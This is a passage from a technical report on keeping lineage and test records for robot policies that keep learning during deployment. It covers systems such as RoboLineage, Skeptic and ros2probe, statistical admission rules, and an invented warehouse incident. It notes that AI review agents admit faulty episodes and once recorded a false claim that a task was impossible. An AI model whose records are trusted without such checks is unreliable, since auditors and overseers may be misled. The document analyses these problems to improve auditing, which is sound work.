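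| Test results | What did anyone know about the new version before its release? |
| Approval | Which person or rule let it through? |
| Switch time for each robot | Which version was a given robot running at a given moment? |

A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so an auditor can use it to confirm that an archived checkpoint is the one robot 7 loaded. Since SOP sends out only the parts of the policy that training has changed, the record needs either a hash of the complete policy as it runs on the robot or a second hash for the frozen part.

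A seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices. The learner draws data at random and adds random noise to the recorded movements, which is how the policies in all three fleets learn. Two runs that differ only in their seeds usually end with different weights. Settings include everything an engineer can adjust without changing the code, such as α, the length of the loss window and which parts of the network stay frozen.

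If a policy update is released without a test or approval, as in a loop like SOP's, the record should contain the word "none" in the test and approval fields, because an auditor can't distinguish a blank field from a lost entry.

Operators are unlikely to want to fill in nine fields every 25 training steps. They could instead keep one record for the whole training run and add a short entry for each version that a robot loads. Robots never load many of the versions. For example, a robot that spends several minutes folding a shirt skips every version the learner publishes during that time.

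### RoboLineage

*RoboLineage* (2026) presents open-source software that keeps a large part of this record automatically. It stores lineage as a graph of small files with typed links between them. An update leaves a trail through the graph:

recorded episode → review → admission decision → dataset lock → training run → policy version → evaluation → release decision

Every file has an identifier, a creation time, the name of whatever produced it, a hash of its contents and a list of the files it depends on. Each link has a type that describes the relation, such as "reviews", "admits", "freezes" or "evaluates". An investigator could start from the checkpoint on robot 7 and follow the links back to the episodes behind it and the reasons for admitting them. The investigator could also start from an episode that turned out to be faulty and find every later version that descends from it. Like RegenHarness,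 the software appends corrections instead of overwriting earlier decisions.

The dataset lock is a fixed list of the selected episodes, with their hashes and the command that prepared them for training. RoboLineage writes it before training starts, which prevents anyone from changing the list after seeing how the policy performed. The release decision is recorded in a ticket that recommends deploying the new version, holding it, going back to an earlier one or collecting more data. The ticket also has space for the approval and lists the version to return to if something goes wrong.

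When a person overrules an automatic decision, the software keeps both decisions. The override entry records who made the change, which field they changed, what evidence they cited and whether the change affects training. In one case, the software rejected an episode in which a robot appeared to open a drawer only partway. The operator had let go of the handle after the drawer passed the required distance, so the attempt had succeeded. The override restored the episode to the training set, and the log kept the original reason for rejection.

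The design doesn't cover everything in the table. Its minimal policy record has no fields for seeds, sampler state or data order, although a hash of the configuration may cover a seed that engineers set there. A lock written before training also doesn't fit a system like SOP, whose data grows during the run. For such a system, the numbered snapshots from *Learning while Deploying* could serve the same purpose at each step. RoboLineage leaves the switch to a new version to the lab's own software, so a release ticket doesn't show whether or when a given robot loaded that version. Its developers have not tested it on distributed fleets.

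### How well the software reviews episodes

RoboLineage decides which episodes are fit for training using AI models that look at images. One takes snapshots at important moments in the episode, such as when the gripper closes. After the episode, another reviews the evidence in separate packets, including one for the final state and one for the moments after it.

The test used 500 episodes from 25 tasks, which two experts had labeled independently before agreeing on final labels. The full system matched the experts' final decision on what to do with 96.4% of the episodes. It admitted 4 of the 194 episodes that the experts had rejected, or 2.1%. The same AI model, given ordinary video frames without the snapshots and packets, matched the experts on 79.6% of the episodes and admitted 16.0% of the rejected ones. The experts had agreed with each other on 98% of these decisions before settling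 their differences, so the full system came close to the level of agreement between experts.

The system also wrongly excluded 14 of the 306 good episodes from training. It set aside 74 of the 500 episodes for a person to inspect, and operators later changed 18 of those decisions.

On eight other tasks, human experts and an operator using RoboLineage each chose 60 training episodes from the same 100. Policies trained on the experts' choices succeeded in 93.1% of trials, and those trained on the operator's choices succeeded in 92.7%. Preparing 30 episodes for training took people 130 minutes by hand and 54 minutes with the software. Operating the robot took about 40 of those minutes in both cases.

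The closed-loop test examined whether the accumulated history helps improve a policy. In each of three rounds, the software analyzed the policy's failures and recommended what to demonstrate next, and people then added 30 demonstrations. A comparison version had the same current failures to analyze but no record of earlier rounds or policies.

| Final success rate | Stacking cubes | Opening a drawer |
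|---|---|---|
| Policy before the first round | 25.0% | 26.7% |
| Random extra demonstrations | 36.7% | 37.8% |
| Recommendations without history | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| Recommendations with history | 83.3% | 78.9% |
| Recommendations from a human expert | 86.7% | 81.1% |

Keeping the history added about 12 to 13 percentage points. The exact figure is uncertain because the team used only two tasks and three runs per method. They also did not test the contributions of the locks or tickets separately. Still, the result gives operators a reason to keep lineage even if no auditor asks for it.

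### Records that AI agents write

In RoboLineage, ordinary code computes the hashes, checks that each file has the right fields and freezes the dataset. AI agents write much of the rest of the record. They judge whether an episode succeeded, where it went wrong and whether it is useful for training, and they write the summaries that people are most likely to read.

The format check doesn't establish whether a judgment is true, and neither did RoboDoctor's check on its lessons. In one of the false admissions, a stack of cubes looked stable in the last camera view but slid after the gripper let go. The dataset lock would list that episode with a valid hash, and nothing would distinguish it from the other accepted episodes. The team could count such errors only because experts had labeled all 500 episodes. At the same rate, a warehouse that recorded 1,000 similar episodes a week would train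 on about eight that it should have rejected.

How often an agent admits a bad episode depends on the model. On a subset of 200 episodes, 100 of them bad, the main model admitted 2 of the bad ones. A smaller model that ran on the lab's own computers admitted 6 and agreed with the experts in only 83.5% of cases. An entry that an agent wrote should therefore include the model's name and version, the instructions it received and the frames it looked at.

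A more serious weakness is that RoboLineage evaluates new policies with the same kind of review it uses to admit episodes. If the model can't detect from the camera angle that an arm has passed the shelf edge, it may admit episodes that teach this movement and later approve the policy that learned it. The agent that summarizes progress across versions normally reads other agents' summaries instead of the video, so it is unlikely to catch the error. An auditor might then treat three consistent entries as independent confirmation when they all depend on one misjudged image. A test that doesn't use the same model, such as a sensor at the shelf edge, would provide better evidence than another review by that model.

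None of this justifies keeping agents out of the record, since in most labs the likely alternative is that nobody writes down why an episode was admitted. But readers need to know whether each entry came from a measurement, a person or a model.

### A sample record for robot 7

The record below is for Thursday's 14:00 update in the invented warehouse, assuming the server uses SOP's sampling formula. Its hashes are shortened, and codes replace people's names.

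| Field | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Record | U-212, closed Thursday, November 12, 2026, 14:30:00 | Server |
| Parent version | P-211, released at 11:00, hash 9c41…e07b | Server |
| New version | P-212, hash of the complete policy 5fd2…18ac; vision and movement parts changed, language part frozen | Server |
| Data | 186 episodes with corrections since Monday and 2,400 older episodes; arrival times in file D-212, hash 03be…77c9; two episodes from robot 9 arrived too late | Server |
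| Rejected episodes | Nine: blurred camera (4), box not placed (5) | Review model V-3 |
| Overrides | One: episode R5-1111-0140 readmitted, "box was already damaged" | Supervisor S-02 |
| Sampling | Share of new data 0.74 at the start, 0.51 at the end; α = 2, window 200 steps, limits 0.2 and 0.8; all 96,000 draws in file S-212, hash b8a6…40f1 | Server |
| Seeds | Sampler 48213, training noise 90077 | Server |
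| Code and settings | Code version 8b13f0e, settings hash c2d0…95ee; 1,500 steps of 64 frames, from 11:30 to 13:10 | Server |
| Corrections | Eleven workers, all listed in D-212. Most frequently drawn: worker W-04, robot 3, Tuesday 10:12, episode R3-1110-0233, arm pushed 6 cm deeper, 412 draws | Server |
| Reason for that correction | From the worker: none given. From the video: "Robot stops short; worker demonstrates full reach" | Worker's panel; review model V-3 |
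| Tests | 40 placements on the test shelf, 38 successful (parent version: 36). Reach past the shelf edge: not measured | Test software |
| Approval | Rule A-5, "at least as many successes as the parent version", set by engineer E-01 on August 3. Review by a person: none | Server |
| Switch times | Robot 1 14:01:10; 2 14:00:52; 3 14:01:37; 4 14:02:05; 5 14:21:40 (charging); 6 14:01:02; **7 14:02:18, after episode R7-1112-0318**; 8 14:01:49; 9 14:03:26; 10 14:01:15 | Each robot |
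| Other stored state on robot 7 | Camera calibration of November 2, notes version 18, no adapter | Robot 7 |
| Version to return to | P-211, stored on the server | Server |

An investigator can tell from this record that robot 7 had been running P-212 for about 38 minutes when it struck the worker at 14:40. A technician can load P-212 on Friday and compare it with P-211 on the same shelf. The calibration date rules out a recalibration over lunch, though someone may still have knocked the camera.

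The test entry is more troubling than anything in the training data because it shows that P-212 passed by placing more boxes than its parent version, and that nobody measured how far the arm moved. The other nine robots loaded the same version, so the safety staff have grounds to stop them before anyone knows the cause.

Tuesday's correction is only a possible cause, because finding out what one episode contributed takes experiments with the policy. The record's explanation for the correction comes from a model that had only the video, so W-04 may remember a reason the model missed, such as a jammed box.

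## When a log may say that a skill was acquired

In the record for the 14:00 update, the new policy version, P-212, placed 38 of 40 boxes on the test shelf and its parent placed 36. This doesn't show an improvement, because luck could easily produce a difference of two boxes. With so few trials, P-212's true success rate could be anywhere from about 83% to 99%, and its parent's from 76% to 97%. Nobody tested a second shelf or any of the robots' other tasks.

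A log entry may read "skill learned" only if the robot failed when tested before the change and passed when tested after it. An auditor needs enough detail to repeat both tests.

### What the entry has to state

A success rate means little without the rule for counting a success. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 methods for controlling robotic hands. The papers for 98 of them state a success criterion, and no two criteria are the same. One requires the hand to hold an object 10 centimeters above the table for 20 seconds, while another accepts half a second in simulation. In a third, the trial ends when the controller predicts that it has reached the goal, so the controller's own output helps determine whether it succeeded.

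Only 70 of the 113 papers give the number of trials behind a success rate. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, ten trials leave an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way when the true rate is near 50%. It recommends at least 100 trials for any claim about a single task, which narrows the uncertainty to about 10 points. *Physical AI* calculates that even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 83.2%.

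These calculations assume that the trials are independent. If the twelfth box falls over and blocks the place for the thirteenth, one mistake counts as two failures. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which each job starts from whatever state the last one left behind, warns that counting such jobs as separate trials understates the uncertainty. It recommends comparing whole runs or correcting for the dependence. The entry should therefore include the number of boxes and how often someone reset the shelf.

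The log also needs to state the rule for when to stop testing. A tester who stops as soon as the score looks good will overstate the score. Sequential tests account for early stopping, and *Physical AI* describes one that needs up to 32% fewer trials at the same reliability. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to scores finer than pass or fail.

The test conditions include whether the policy trained on the same starting positions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies*, examined a published checkpoint and estimated that training on the test's starting positions had added 16.8 points to its reported score, about a fifth of the total. In their experiments, each new version and its parent attempted the same 200 newly drawn starting positions, and the software kept the new version only if it did at least as well. When they removed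 this check from a weak training method, success fell from 58.5% to 7%.

An operator who doesn't test the parent version may log an old ability as a new one. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Robo-COP, a system in which a language model directs a vision-language-action model (VLA) and a set of scripted movements. In one simulated task, putting bananas in a bin, the original VLA succeeded in every held-out trial before any learning during deployment. An operator who first tested that task after an update might have credited the update with a skill the VLA already had.

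Help during a trial can also hide a failure. When a candidate VLA fails at a step, Robo-COP falls back on the older VLA or a scripted movement, and the task may succeed anyway. The software therefore evaluates each call to the candidate separately. In a warehouse, a worker's nudge can hide a failure in the same way, so a trial in which someone intervened should not count as a success of the policy.

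The invented entries below describe a later version, P-230, and use a pass mark of 80 successes in 100 trials.

| Field | Skill acquired | Skill lost |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Place a shrink-wrapped box on the middle shelf | Place a tall box on the top shelf |
| Conditions | Robot 2, test shelf, full lighting; starting positions drawn after training; shelf reset before every trial | The same, with half the lights off |
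| Success measure | Box upright within 60 seconds, arm never past the shelf edge, no help; judged by shelf sensors | The same |
| Trials | 100 per version, number fixed in advance | 100 per version, number fixed in advance |
| Result | P-230: 91 successes | P-230: 52 successes |
| Comparison | Parent version P-229: 34 successes | P-221, the last version tested: 88 successes |
| Other stored state | Notes version 21, calibration of November 16 | The same |
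| Older skills retested | Five of eight; tall boxes failed | Does not apply |

The three skills that nobody retested matter as much to an auditor as the five that were retested. Robo-COP compares a candidate with the current policy on skills that earlier updates added, but only on those that the candidate used often enough during its evaluation, so the check can miss the loss of a rarely used skill. Robo-COP handles old advice well. After each decision on a candidate, it keeps earlier warnings against using the VLA but marks them as unverified for the current checkpoint. An operator could treat old test results the same way, since a pass by P-221 is only indirect evidence about P-230.

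### Forgetting as a logged event

An update can remove a skill as well as add one, and a log that records only gains would lead readers to think that the robot never gets worse. Researchers disagree about how often vision-language-action models forget. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) reports severe forgetting after simple fine-tuning on a sequence of real-world demonstrations. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) finds that large pretrained models keep old skills much better than small ones trained from scratch.

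The answer also depends on where the robot is retested. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) trained the vision-language-action model Pi0 on four sets of simulated tasks, one task after another. Half of each training batch was stored data from earlier tasks. After each new task, they retested the old ones and measured how much success had changed since the model first learned them. In familiar scenes, the average change ranged from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 3.6.

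They then changed the scenes, for example by altering the lighting, the camera angle, the layout of the objects or the wording of the instruction. With these changes, the average losses on the four sets were 40, 48, 42 and 16 points. Success often fell to about zero after the policy learned only one or two more tasks. An operator who retests robots only on the usual shelf under the usual lights could miss a loss this large, so the invented entry includes a test with half the lights off.

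A failed retest doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* finds that knowledge can persist inside the network after performance drops. In the changed scenes, Ruiz and colleagues could still partly read the positions of the gripper and the object from the network's internal values, but only with a decoder fitted to those scenes. The log entry should therefore record the failed test and leave open what the network retains. A skill that seems lost might return after a little training, or after an update meant for something else.

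The loss is harder to date than an update. The entry for tall boxes shows only that the skill was lost between P-221 and P-230. If the operator kept the checkpoints in between, a tester can try one from the middle and keep halving the range, which takes three or four more tests here. This works only if the skill was lost once and not regained.

### Showing that an old skill has survived

Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, worked out how much testing it takes to show that an update has not damaged older skills. They propose an admission contract, a set of conditions that a new policy must meet before the robot uses it. Let S be 1 for a successful trial and 0 for a failure. For each task j, the gain gⱼ is the average of S(new policy) − S(reference policy) over the possible starting positions. The contract requires

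g₀ ≥ η on the new task, where the reference is the current policy, and

gⱼ ≥ −εⱼ on each protected old task, where the reference is a stored earlier policy.

The new policy must improve on the new task by at least η and may lose at most εⱼ on each old task j. The operator fixes the tasks, margins and number of trials before testing starts. In each pair of trials, both policies attempt the same task from the same starting position. The result X is 1 if only the new policy succeeds, −1 if only the reference policy succeeds, and 0 if both succeed or both fail.

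The average of X in a test is an estimate of the true gain, so the rule uses a confidence interval around it. The operator accepts the update if the lower end of every interval meets its threshold, rejects it if the upper end of any interval falls below its threshold, and otherwise defers the decision.

Suppose there are three comparisons, a margin of 5% and a 5% limit on the chance of ever accepting an update that breaks the contract. Because there will be many attempts, each gets a smaller share of that 5% than the one before. Attempt number t gets α = 6 × 0.05 / (π²t²), where π is the constant 3.14, not a policy. The first attempt gets about 0.0304, and the shares for all attempts add up to 0.05.

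One standard interval, due to Hoeffding, uses only the fact that X lies between −1 and 1. For n pairs and m comparisons, it extends √(2 ln(2m/α) / n) to either side of the average. It is this wide even if the two policies tie in every single pair. To bring the width down to 0.05, the operator needs

n ≥ 2 ln(6 / 0.0304) / 0.05², or 4,229 pairs per comparison.

With two policies and three comparisons, that comes to 25,374 episodes to certify that nothing has changed.

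The alternative counts how often the policies disagree. If the reference never succeeds alone in n pairs, the true rate of such losses is at most 1 − β^(1/n), where β = α/(4m), here about 0.00253. The operator now needs

n ≥ ln β / ln 0.95, or 117 pairs per comparison.

That is 702 episodes for the same guarantee. The saving is greatest when the two policies almost always agree on old tasks. Ma and Wu caution that updates to a VLA's shared weights may cause far more disagreement, and that proving a gain on the new task can take more trials.

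At a box a minute, 702 episodes would take nearly twelve hours of robot time, and the warehouse updates its policy three times a day. The number of pairs required per comparison also grows with the number of attempted updates, reaching 386 by the thousandth, about a year in. The 40 placements for P-212 are far too few. Even if P-212 repeated all its parent's successes, and this were the only comparison on the first attempt, the interval would still include a loss of about 11 percentage points. Under this rule with a 5% margin, the operator would have deferred the 14:00 update.

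### What strict checks cost

Ma and Wu tested the rules in a very simple simulator. The robot pushes an object once and succeeds if the object stops close enough to a target distance. The ten tasks differ in how easily the object slides, and the software always has the correct task label. The simulator doesn't include cameras, contact physics or sequences of movements. At every step, one of the candidate updates leaves behavior on old tasks unchanged, which suits the method that counts disagreements.

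The experiment consisted of 32 simulations with eight updates each. When every rule judged the same 256 updates with a budget of 2,000 episodes per update, the paired-binomial rule admitted 81 and the range-based rule admitted none. With 20,000 episodes per update, the paired-binomial rule admitted 229. The range-based rule still admitted none, because even that budget allows only 3,333 pairs in each of three comparisons. None of the admitted updates broke the contract.

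In a second set of runs, each decision affected what the policy learned next. A missed opportunity is a round in which at least one candidate met the contract, but the rule adopted none of the candidates that met it.

| Rule, with 2,000 episodes per update | Updates adopted | Opportunities missed | Final success | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0% | 100% | 31.4% | 0 points |
| Train on the new task only, no check | 100% | 99.4% | 28.1% | 79.9 points |
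| Train with replay, no check | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0 points |
| Range-based check | 0% | 100% | 31.4% | 0 points |
| Paired-binomial check | 37.1% | 60.4% | 59.6% | 0 points |

Replay training without a check beat the best check by 40 points. It broke the contract in 5.9% of its updates, but only because the new task improved too little, never because the policy forgot an old one. The test was easy for replay, though, because the buffer could hold every demonstration. The losses Ruiz and colleagues measured in changed scenes suggest a real VLA could need more protection than replay gives. Even so, an operator who adopts a strict check should expect to reject many useful updates.

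Ma and Wu would log rejected and deferred updates as well as accepted ones, for two reasons. First, a check that accepts nothing will never admit a harmful update, so a useless check can look perfect if the log contains only accepted updates. Second, the guarantee divides its 5% among all attempts. If nineteen candidates fail and the operator logs only the twentieth, which passed, an auditor will mistake it for the first attempt and trust the result too much.

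The log can show how many updates the operator rejected, but not how many of those were good. Ma and Wu found out by testing every candidate from 4,096 starting positions per task, which took over a million extra episodes per simulation. Nobody could run that many episodes with real boxes, but if the operator keeps the rejected checkpoints, an auditor can test a sample of them.

The trials must also take place in the robot's actual environment. In a separate experiment, software searched for a good pushing action using an imperfect learned model of how objects slide. After 256 tries, the model predicted a success rate about 41 points higher than the true one. Drawing fresh test cases from the same model did not help. Scores from a learned model may help choose a candidate, but they can't replace the trials in a skill entry.

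### The reference policy has to improve too

In a hypothetical example from Ma and Wu, a robot succeeds at a task 30% of the time when the operator first installs it. Some updates raise this rate to 90%, and a later one lowers it to 26%. If the operator always compares new versions with the original policy and allows a loss of five percentage points, the last update passes, because 26% is within five points of 30%. The log then shows that every check passed, even though the robot has lost most of its ability.

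Their remedy is to replace the reference after an accepted update only if the lower end of the interval is at or above zero, which means the new policy is very probably no worse than the old reference. With a reference at 90%, the drop to 26% would fail this test. The reference does not change if an improvement is real but too small to certify.

Comparing each version with its immediate parent rather than a reference policy, as the warehouse does, can let small losses add up. If the rule allows a four-point loss per update, ten updates can lose 40 points. A skill entry should therefore name the reference policy and give the date when it became the reference.

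The guarantee covers only tasks on the protected list. Ma and Wu limit the length of that list because each task on it requires more trials. A task that drops off the list loses its protection. The log also needs to record when this happens, because afterward the absence of a forgetting event no longer shows that anyone checked for one.

### Admission to a skill library

Robots that store skills as text or code face a similar decision about what to keep. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which coding agents write robot programs, repair them after failures and save the repairs in a shared library. The kinds of skill are not fixed in advance. An entry might describe how to approach a radio on a table from another side when the path planner keeps failing.

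Before a repair enters the library, a second agent receives only the repair's description and attempts the original task. The coordinator admits the repair if the second agent reproduces its success. Each entry records the source task, the starting states used in development and the result on separate test states. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the check happens only once, so an entry may become outdated or misleading as the library grows.

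*Skeptic* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a more basic gap, found when ASPIRE was run with a smaller language model, Qwen3.8-27B. In one case, a program failed to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket from all 15 development starting states. The agent concluded that a narrow, top-heavy bottle could not be placed there and proposed this as a lesson. The verifier followed the description, failed too, and judged the lesson sound. An agent working on a similar task with tomato sauce then cited the lesson and failed all 50 of its test episodes. Another run of the same system reached 88% on the salad dressing task, so the claim was false.

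Skeptic adds a second condition: the program behind a proposed skill must itself succeed from at least 8 of the 15 starting states. The salad dressing lesson, with 0 out of 15, would fail. The verifier must still reproduce the repair. A separate service calculates the success rate from the execution records, and the agents can read the library but cannot write to it.

The system also gives agents a log of what each movement physically achieved. If the gripper closes to 4 millimeters and the depth camera detects nothing between the fingers, the system records an empty grasp. It labels each line as a robot reading, a camera observation or an inference.

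With both changes, average success on 80 simulated tasks rose from 63.4% to 78.3%. On seven tasks in a second simulator, it rose from 35.3% to 47.0%. Sun and colleagues audited 60 tasks, and the average number with a false claim of impossibility fell from 19.5 to 8.5 per run.

On those 60 tasks, the original system succeeded 70.1% of the time. Adding the admission rule alone raised this to 81.3%, adding the physical log alone raised it to 80.8%, and adding both raised it to 86.9%. The admission rule alone hardly reduced the number of false claims, but it nearly halved the number of tasks that stayed unsolved because of them. These results come from one language model in simulation, with two full runs of each system in the main comparison.

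The log of movements could also mislead by omission. In one run, a program for turning a stove knob succeeded from 12 of 15 starting states. For the three failures, the log showed that the stove had not moved but did not include the knob's angle. The agent decided that the knob could not be turned and gave up on the task.

Eight successes out of 15 is a sensible threshold for keeping a lesson, but it is weak evidence of a skill. A program that succeeds only 40% of the time reaches it in about one test in five, and the agent picks its program after trying several versions on the same starting states. A library entry should therefore keep the threshold result separate from any later test on new states. It can also include what happened when the robot used the skill. In one of Skeptic's libraries, later agents marked a way of gripping a plate by its rim as useful in 23 attempts and misleading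 in 2.

### Logs indexed by skill

Tests happen occasionally, but a warehouse robot places boxes all day. If the log has an entry for each use of a skill, an auditor can look up every placement before and after an update. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Integration and Improvement of Robotic Assembly using Skill Graph Representations*, built such a log for two industrial arms that assemble Lego models. They define a skill by six parts:

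S = (verb, objects, policy, pre-conditions, post-conditions, evaluator)

For "pick", one pre-condition is that the gripper is empty and the brick is within reach, and a post-condition is that the brick is in the gripper. The evaluator estimates how well the skill will work in a given situation. Each time a robot uses a skill, the system stores the arm's movements, sensor readings, controller inputs and settings, and the results of the checks before and after.

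From these records, the team found failures that the robots had not detected, such as a brick that stayed in the gripper after "place". They then used the stored data to train a camera check for whether the gripper held a brick. They also added a check for small misalignments before each pick and another that compares the half-built model with a simulated copy.

Before the improvements, the robots completed 3 of 14 attempts at four models. Afterwards they completed all four at the first attempt. This is encouraging, but the team counted attempts only until the first success, so the later result rests on one trial per model. A system that succeeds half the time would also complete any given model at the first attempt half the time. Under the standard for a skill entry, the log could record four successful builds but not yet a reliable new ability.

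Everyday use has an advantage over a test because it covers the boxes and lighting the robot actually encounters. But it is a poor substitute for a matched comparison, since the afternoon's boxes may be smaller than the morning's. The success rate may also jump because someone replaced the program that judges success, so each entry needs to record the versions of both that program and the policy.

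A VLA does not divide its work into named skills, so a person or a program has to split the recording into skills afterwards. Robo-COP does this with two AI judges. One checks the executed code and its output, and the other checks video frames. In one example, the first judge accepted a grasp of a coffee cup, but the second detected that the gripper had closed on empty air. When a model sets the skill boundaries and labels, the log should mark them as the model's judgments.

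Checks before and after a movement can also miss what happens in between. For robot 7, "shelf space is free" could be true before the movement and "box stands on the shelf" true after it, even if the arm swung past the edge in between. To catch this, the operator would need a condition that applies throughout the movement.

### Skills that nobody named or tested

Reaching past the shelf edge may itself be a new ability. It would be useful on a deeper shelf, but nobody asked for it, so the log has no name for it and no test covers it. Most of what a large policy can do is likewise unrequested, unnamed and untested. An auditor who finds no entry for an ability cannot conclude that the robot lacks it.

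The log can record observed behavior separately from the skill entries. Suppose the joint positions of all ten robots show no reach past the edge in about 1,800 placements between 11:00 and 14:00, when they were running P-211. If those placements were independent, an auditor could be 95% confident that P-211 reached past the edge less than once in 600 placements under that morning's conditions. Several such reaches by robot 7 after 14:00 would then be a striking difference, but they would not establish a new ability, because P-211 might have done the same in front of the afternoon's shelf.

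Software could search the recordings for behavior that nobody thought to name. Yu and colleagues propose having language models summarize each execution, look for recurring failures and suggest new checks, though they have not yet automated this. A pattern found this way is a reason to run a test, and the test needs fresh trials because the existing recordings were used to choose it.

If the operator still has both checkpoints and the rest of the robot's stored state, they can compare the reach of P-211 and P-212 even months later. Until they do, the accurate entry for this ability is "observed, not tested".

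## Why complete records of online adaptation are hard to keep

The record of the 14:00 update lists a switch time for each of the ten robots. If the wireless network had dropped robot 7's entry, the record would list nine, and an auditor might conclude that robot 7 was still running P-211 when it struck the worker. Nothing in the other nine entries would look wrong. Theodoro (2026) writes in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* that "every log is a claim of completeness". That claim is unusually hard to support for robots that keep learning.

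### Complete relative to a list

No log holds everything that happens in a robot, so completeness only makes sense relative to a declared list of what the log should cover: which kinds of event, on which robots, over what period. If E is the set of listed events that took place and L is the set of events in the log, the log is complete when every member of E is also in L. Otherwise,

share recorded = |E ∩ L| / |E|.

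An auditor can count L, but L alone does not reveal how large E was.

The warehouse's list of what to log could cover every lasting change to stored state, every rejected update and one summary per placement. The operator has to set the list in advance, because otherwise anyone can make an incomplete log count as complete by removing the missing items from the list.

Many logs use a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before. This makes later changes to old entries detectable, but it doesn't reveal events that were never recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with a hash chain kept by the same software that ran an AI agent. The chain exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

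### Storing the images and the weights

The robots in *SOP* carry three color cameras each. If each camera delivers 640 by 480 pixels, at three bytes per pixel and 30 frames a second, the three together produce

3 × 640 × 480 × 3 × 30 ≈ 83 million bytes a second,

or 2.4 terabytes in an eight-hour shift. Ten such robots would fill 24 terabytes a day.

Weights can take up even more space when new versions are frequent. A policy with three billion weights takes up 6 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Saving it every 30 seconds produces 960 copies by the end of the shift, or about 5.8 terabytes. At that size, the warehouse's three updates a day would take up 18 gigabytes, less than four minutes of raw video from one robot.

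Ordinary compression helps only a little. For *Learning in Orbit*, Lupu, Grauer and colleagues (2026) trained an image model on board a small satellite and recorded their experiments with ROS 2, open-source software that connects the parts of many robots. In ground tests, compressing a 5-gigabyte recording to 4 gigabytes took about ten minutes, and the recorder could not finish the file until compression ended, so the team decided to record without compression and compress later.

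Compressing camera images with some loss of detail saves much more. At 150 kilobytes a frame, three cameras produce about 390 gigabytes a shift. But if the policy acted on the original images, replaying the compressed ones may not produce quite the same movements.

An operator can save just the differences between versions of the weights instead of every full version. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that about 99% of a language model's weights were identical before and after a single step of reinforcement learning. Most weights stay the same because training adjusts a precise copy of each weight, while the model runs on a 16-bit copy that cannot represent a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight's value. Small adjustments add up in the precise copy and appear in the 16-bit copy only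 once they are large enough.

Miahi and Belilovsky's software sends 140 megabytes of changed values instead of a 14-gigabyte model, and the receiving computer rebuilds the 16-bit weights exactly. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports sending about 60 to 101 times less data for models with 8 to 671 billion weights. Both systems send weights to other computers, but an operator could archive the same files.

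Robot policies may not shrink as much. SOP publishes a version after 25 training steps rather than one, and larger training steps change more weights. Differences also need a full copy to start from, and one lost file can make every version unusable until the next full copy. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) notes that several of these methods still keep the whole previous version for comparison, so a small file doesn't mean little work. An auditor could run an old version but not resume its training exactly, because the archive lacks the precise copy.

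Saving only what went into the training takes the least storage. At SOP's rate, 960 versions take 24,000 training steps, and a list of the frames drawn in each step comes to about 50 megabytes. Lupu and colleagues similarly sent the satellite 172 kilobytes of training labels instead of finished weights, which would have taken 6.5 megabytes.

| What the operator saves for 960 versions | Approximate size | What else an auditor needs to recover one |
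|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 5.8 terabytes | Nothing |
| Differences, if they are 100 times smaller | 58 gigabytes | An earlier full copy and every difference since |
| Data references and seeds | 50 megabytes | The episodes, the starting weights, the code and a training run that repeats exactly |

Saving a full copy every hour, and only the changes in between, would take about 100 gigabytes a shift. This seems a sensible compromise because it doesn't depend on repeating the training, and losing a file would make at most an hour of versions unrecoverable.

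### Recording competes with the robot

In ROS 2, programs exchange messages on named channels called topics. A camera driver publishes images on a topic, and the policy subscribes to it. The standard recorder, rosbag2, also subscribes and writes what it receives to a file, by default in a format called MCAP. The driver then has to send every image twice. Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *ros2probe*, give the extra traffic as

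ΔB = s · f,

where s is the size of a message and f is the number of messages per second. For the three raw cameras, that is about 660 megabits a second. A gigabit cable carries about 940, so one copy fits and two do not.

Yu and colleagues measured the effect with two laptops connected by such a cable. One sent about 830 megabits a second of camera, laser and motion data. The receiving program lost no messages until rosbag2 started recording every topic, and then it lost 75.5% of them. Recording lighter loads over the cable mostly did no harm. Over a wireless link that resent lost messages, though, recording a single depth camera raised the loss from 1.8% to 41.8%.

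A recorder can make a policy miss camera frames and act on old images, causing the behavior an investigator later tries to explain. If the camera driver and recorder run on the same computer, the recorder's copy of the frames doesn't travel over a cable, but recording still uses memory and processor time.

The recording may also differ from what the policy received. When Yu and colleagues made the network drop 10% of messages at random, the receiving program missed 9.2% and the recorder, rosbag2, missed 11.1%. Only 9% of the messages that the program missed were also missing from the recording. An investigator replaying the file would therefore give the policy images it never received and leave out some that it acted on.

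The recording tool ros2probe copies messages from the network as they pass instead of subscribing to them. It caused no measurable extra message loss, and its recordings contained exactly the messages that the receiving program got. But ros2probe can't observe images that programs on the same computer exchange through shared memory, so on a robot that works this way, it might record no images at all.

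Storage can also be too slow. On a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer, the memory card could not keep up with rosbag2 at 262 megabits a second, so unsaved messages piled up in RAM. The car described in *Minimalistic Autonomous Stack for High-Speed Time-Trial Racing* (2025) records to MCAP files, and its developers can assign data sources to separate threads to avoid losing data or overloading the processor.

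### When an entry has to reach the disk

Logs of fast internal estimates take up little space. The A1 refreshes eight four-byte numbers ten times a second, which adds up to about 9 megabytes in eight hours. The harder problem is writing them to disk before a crash.

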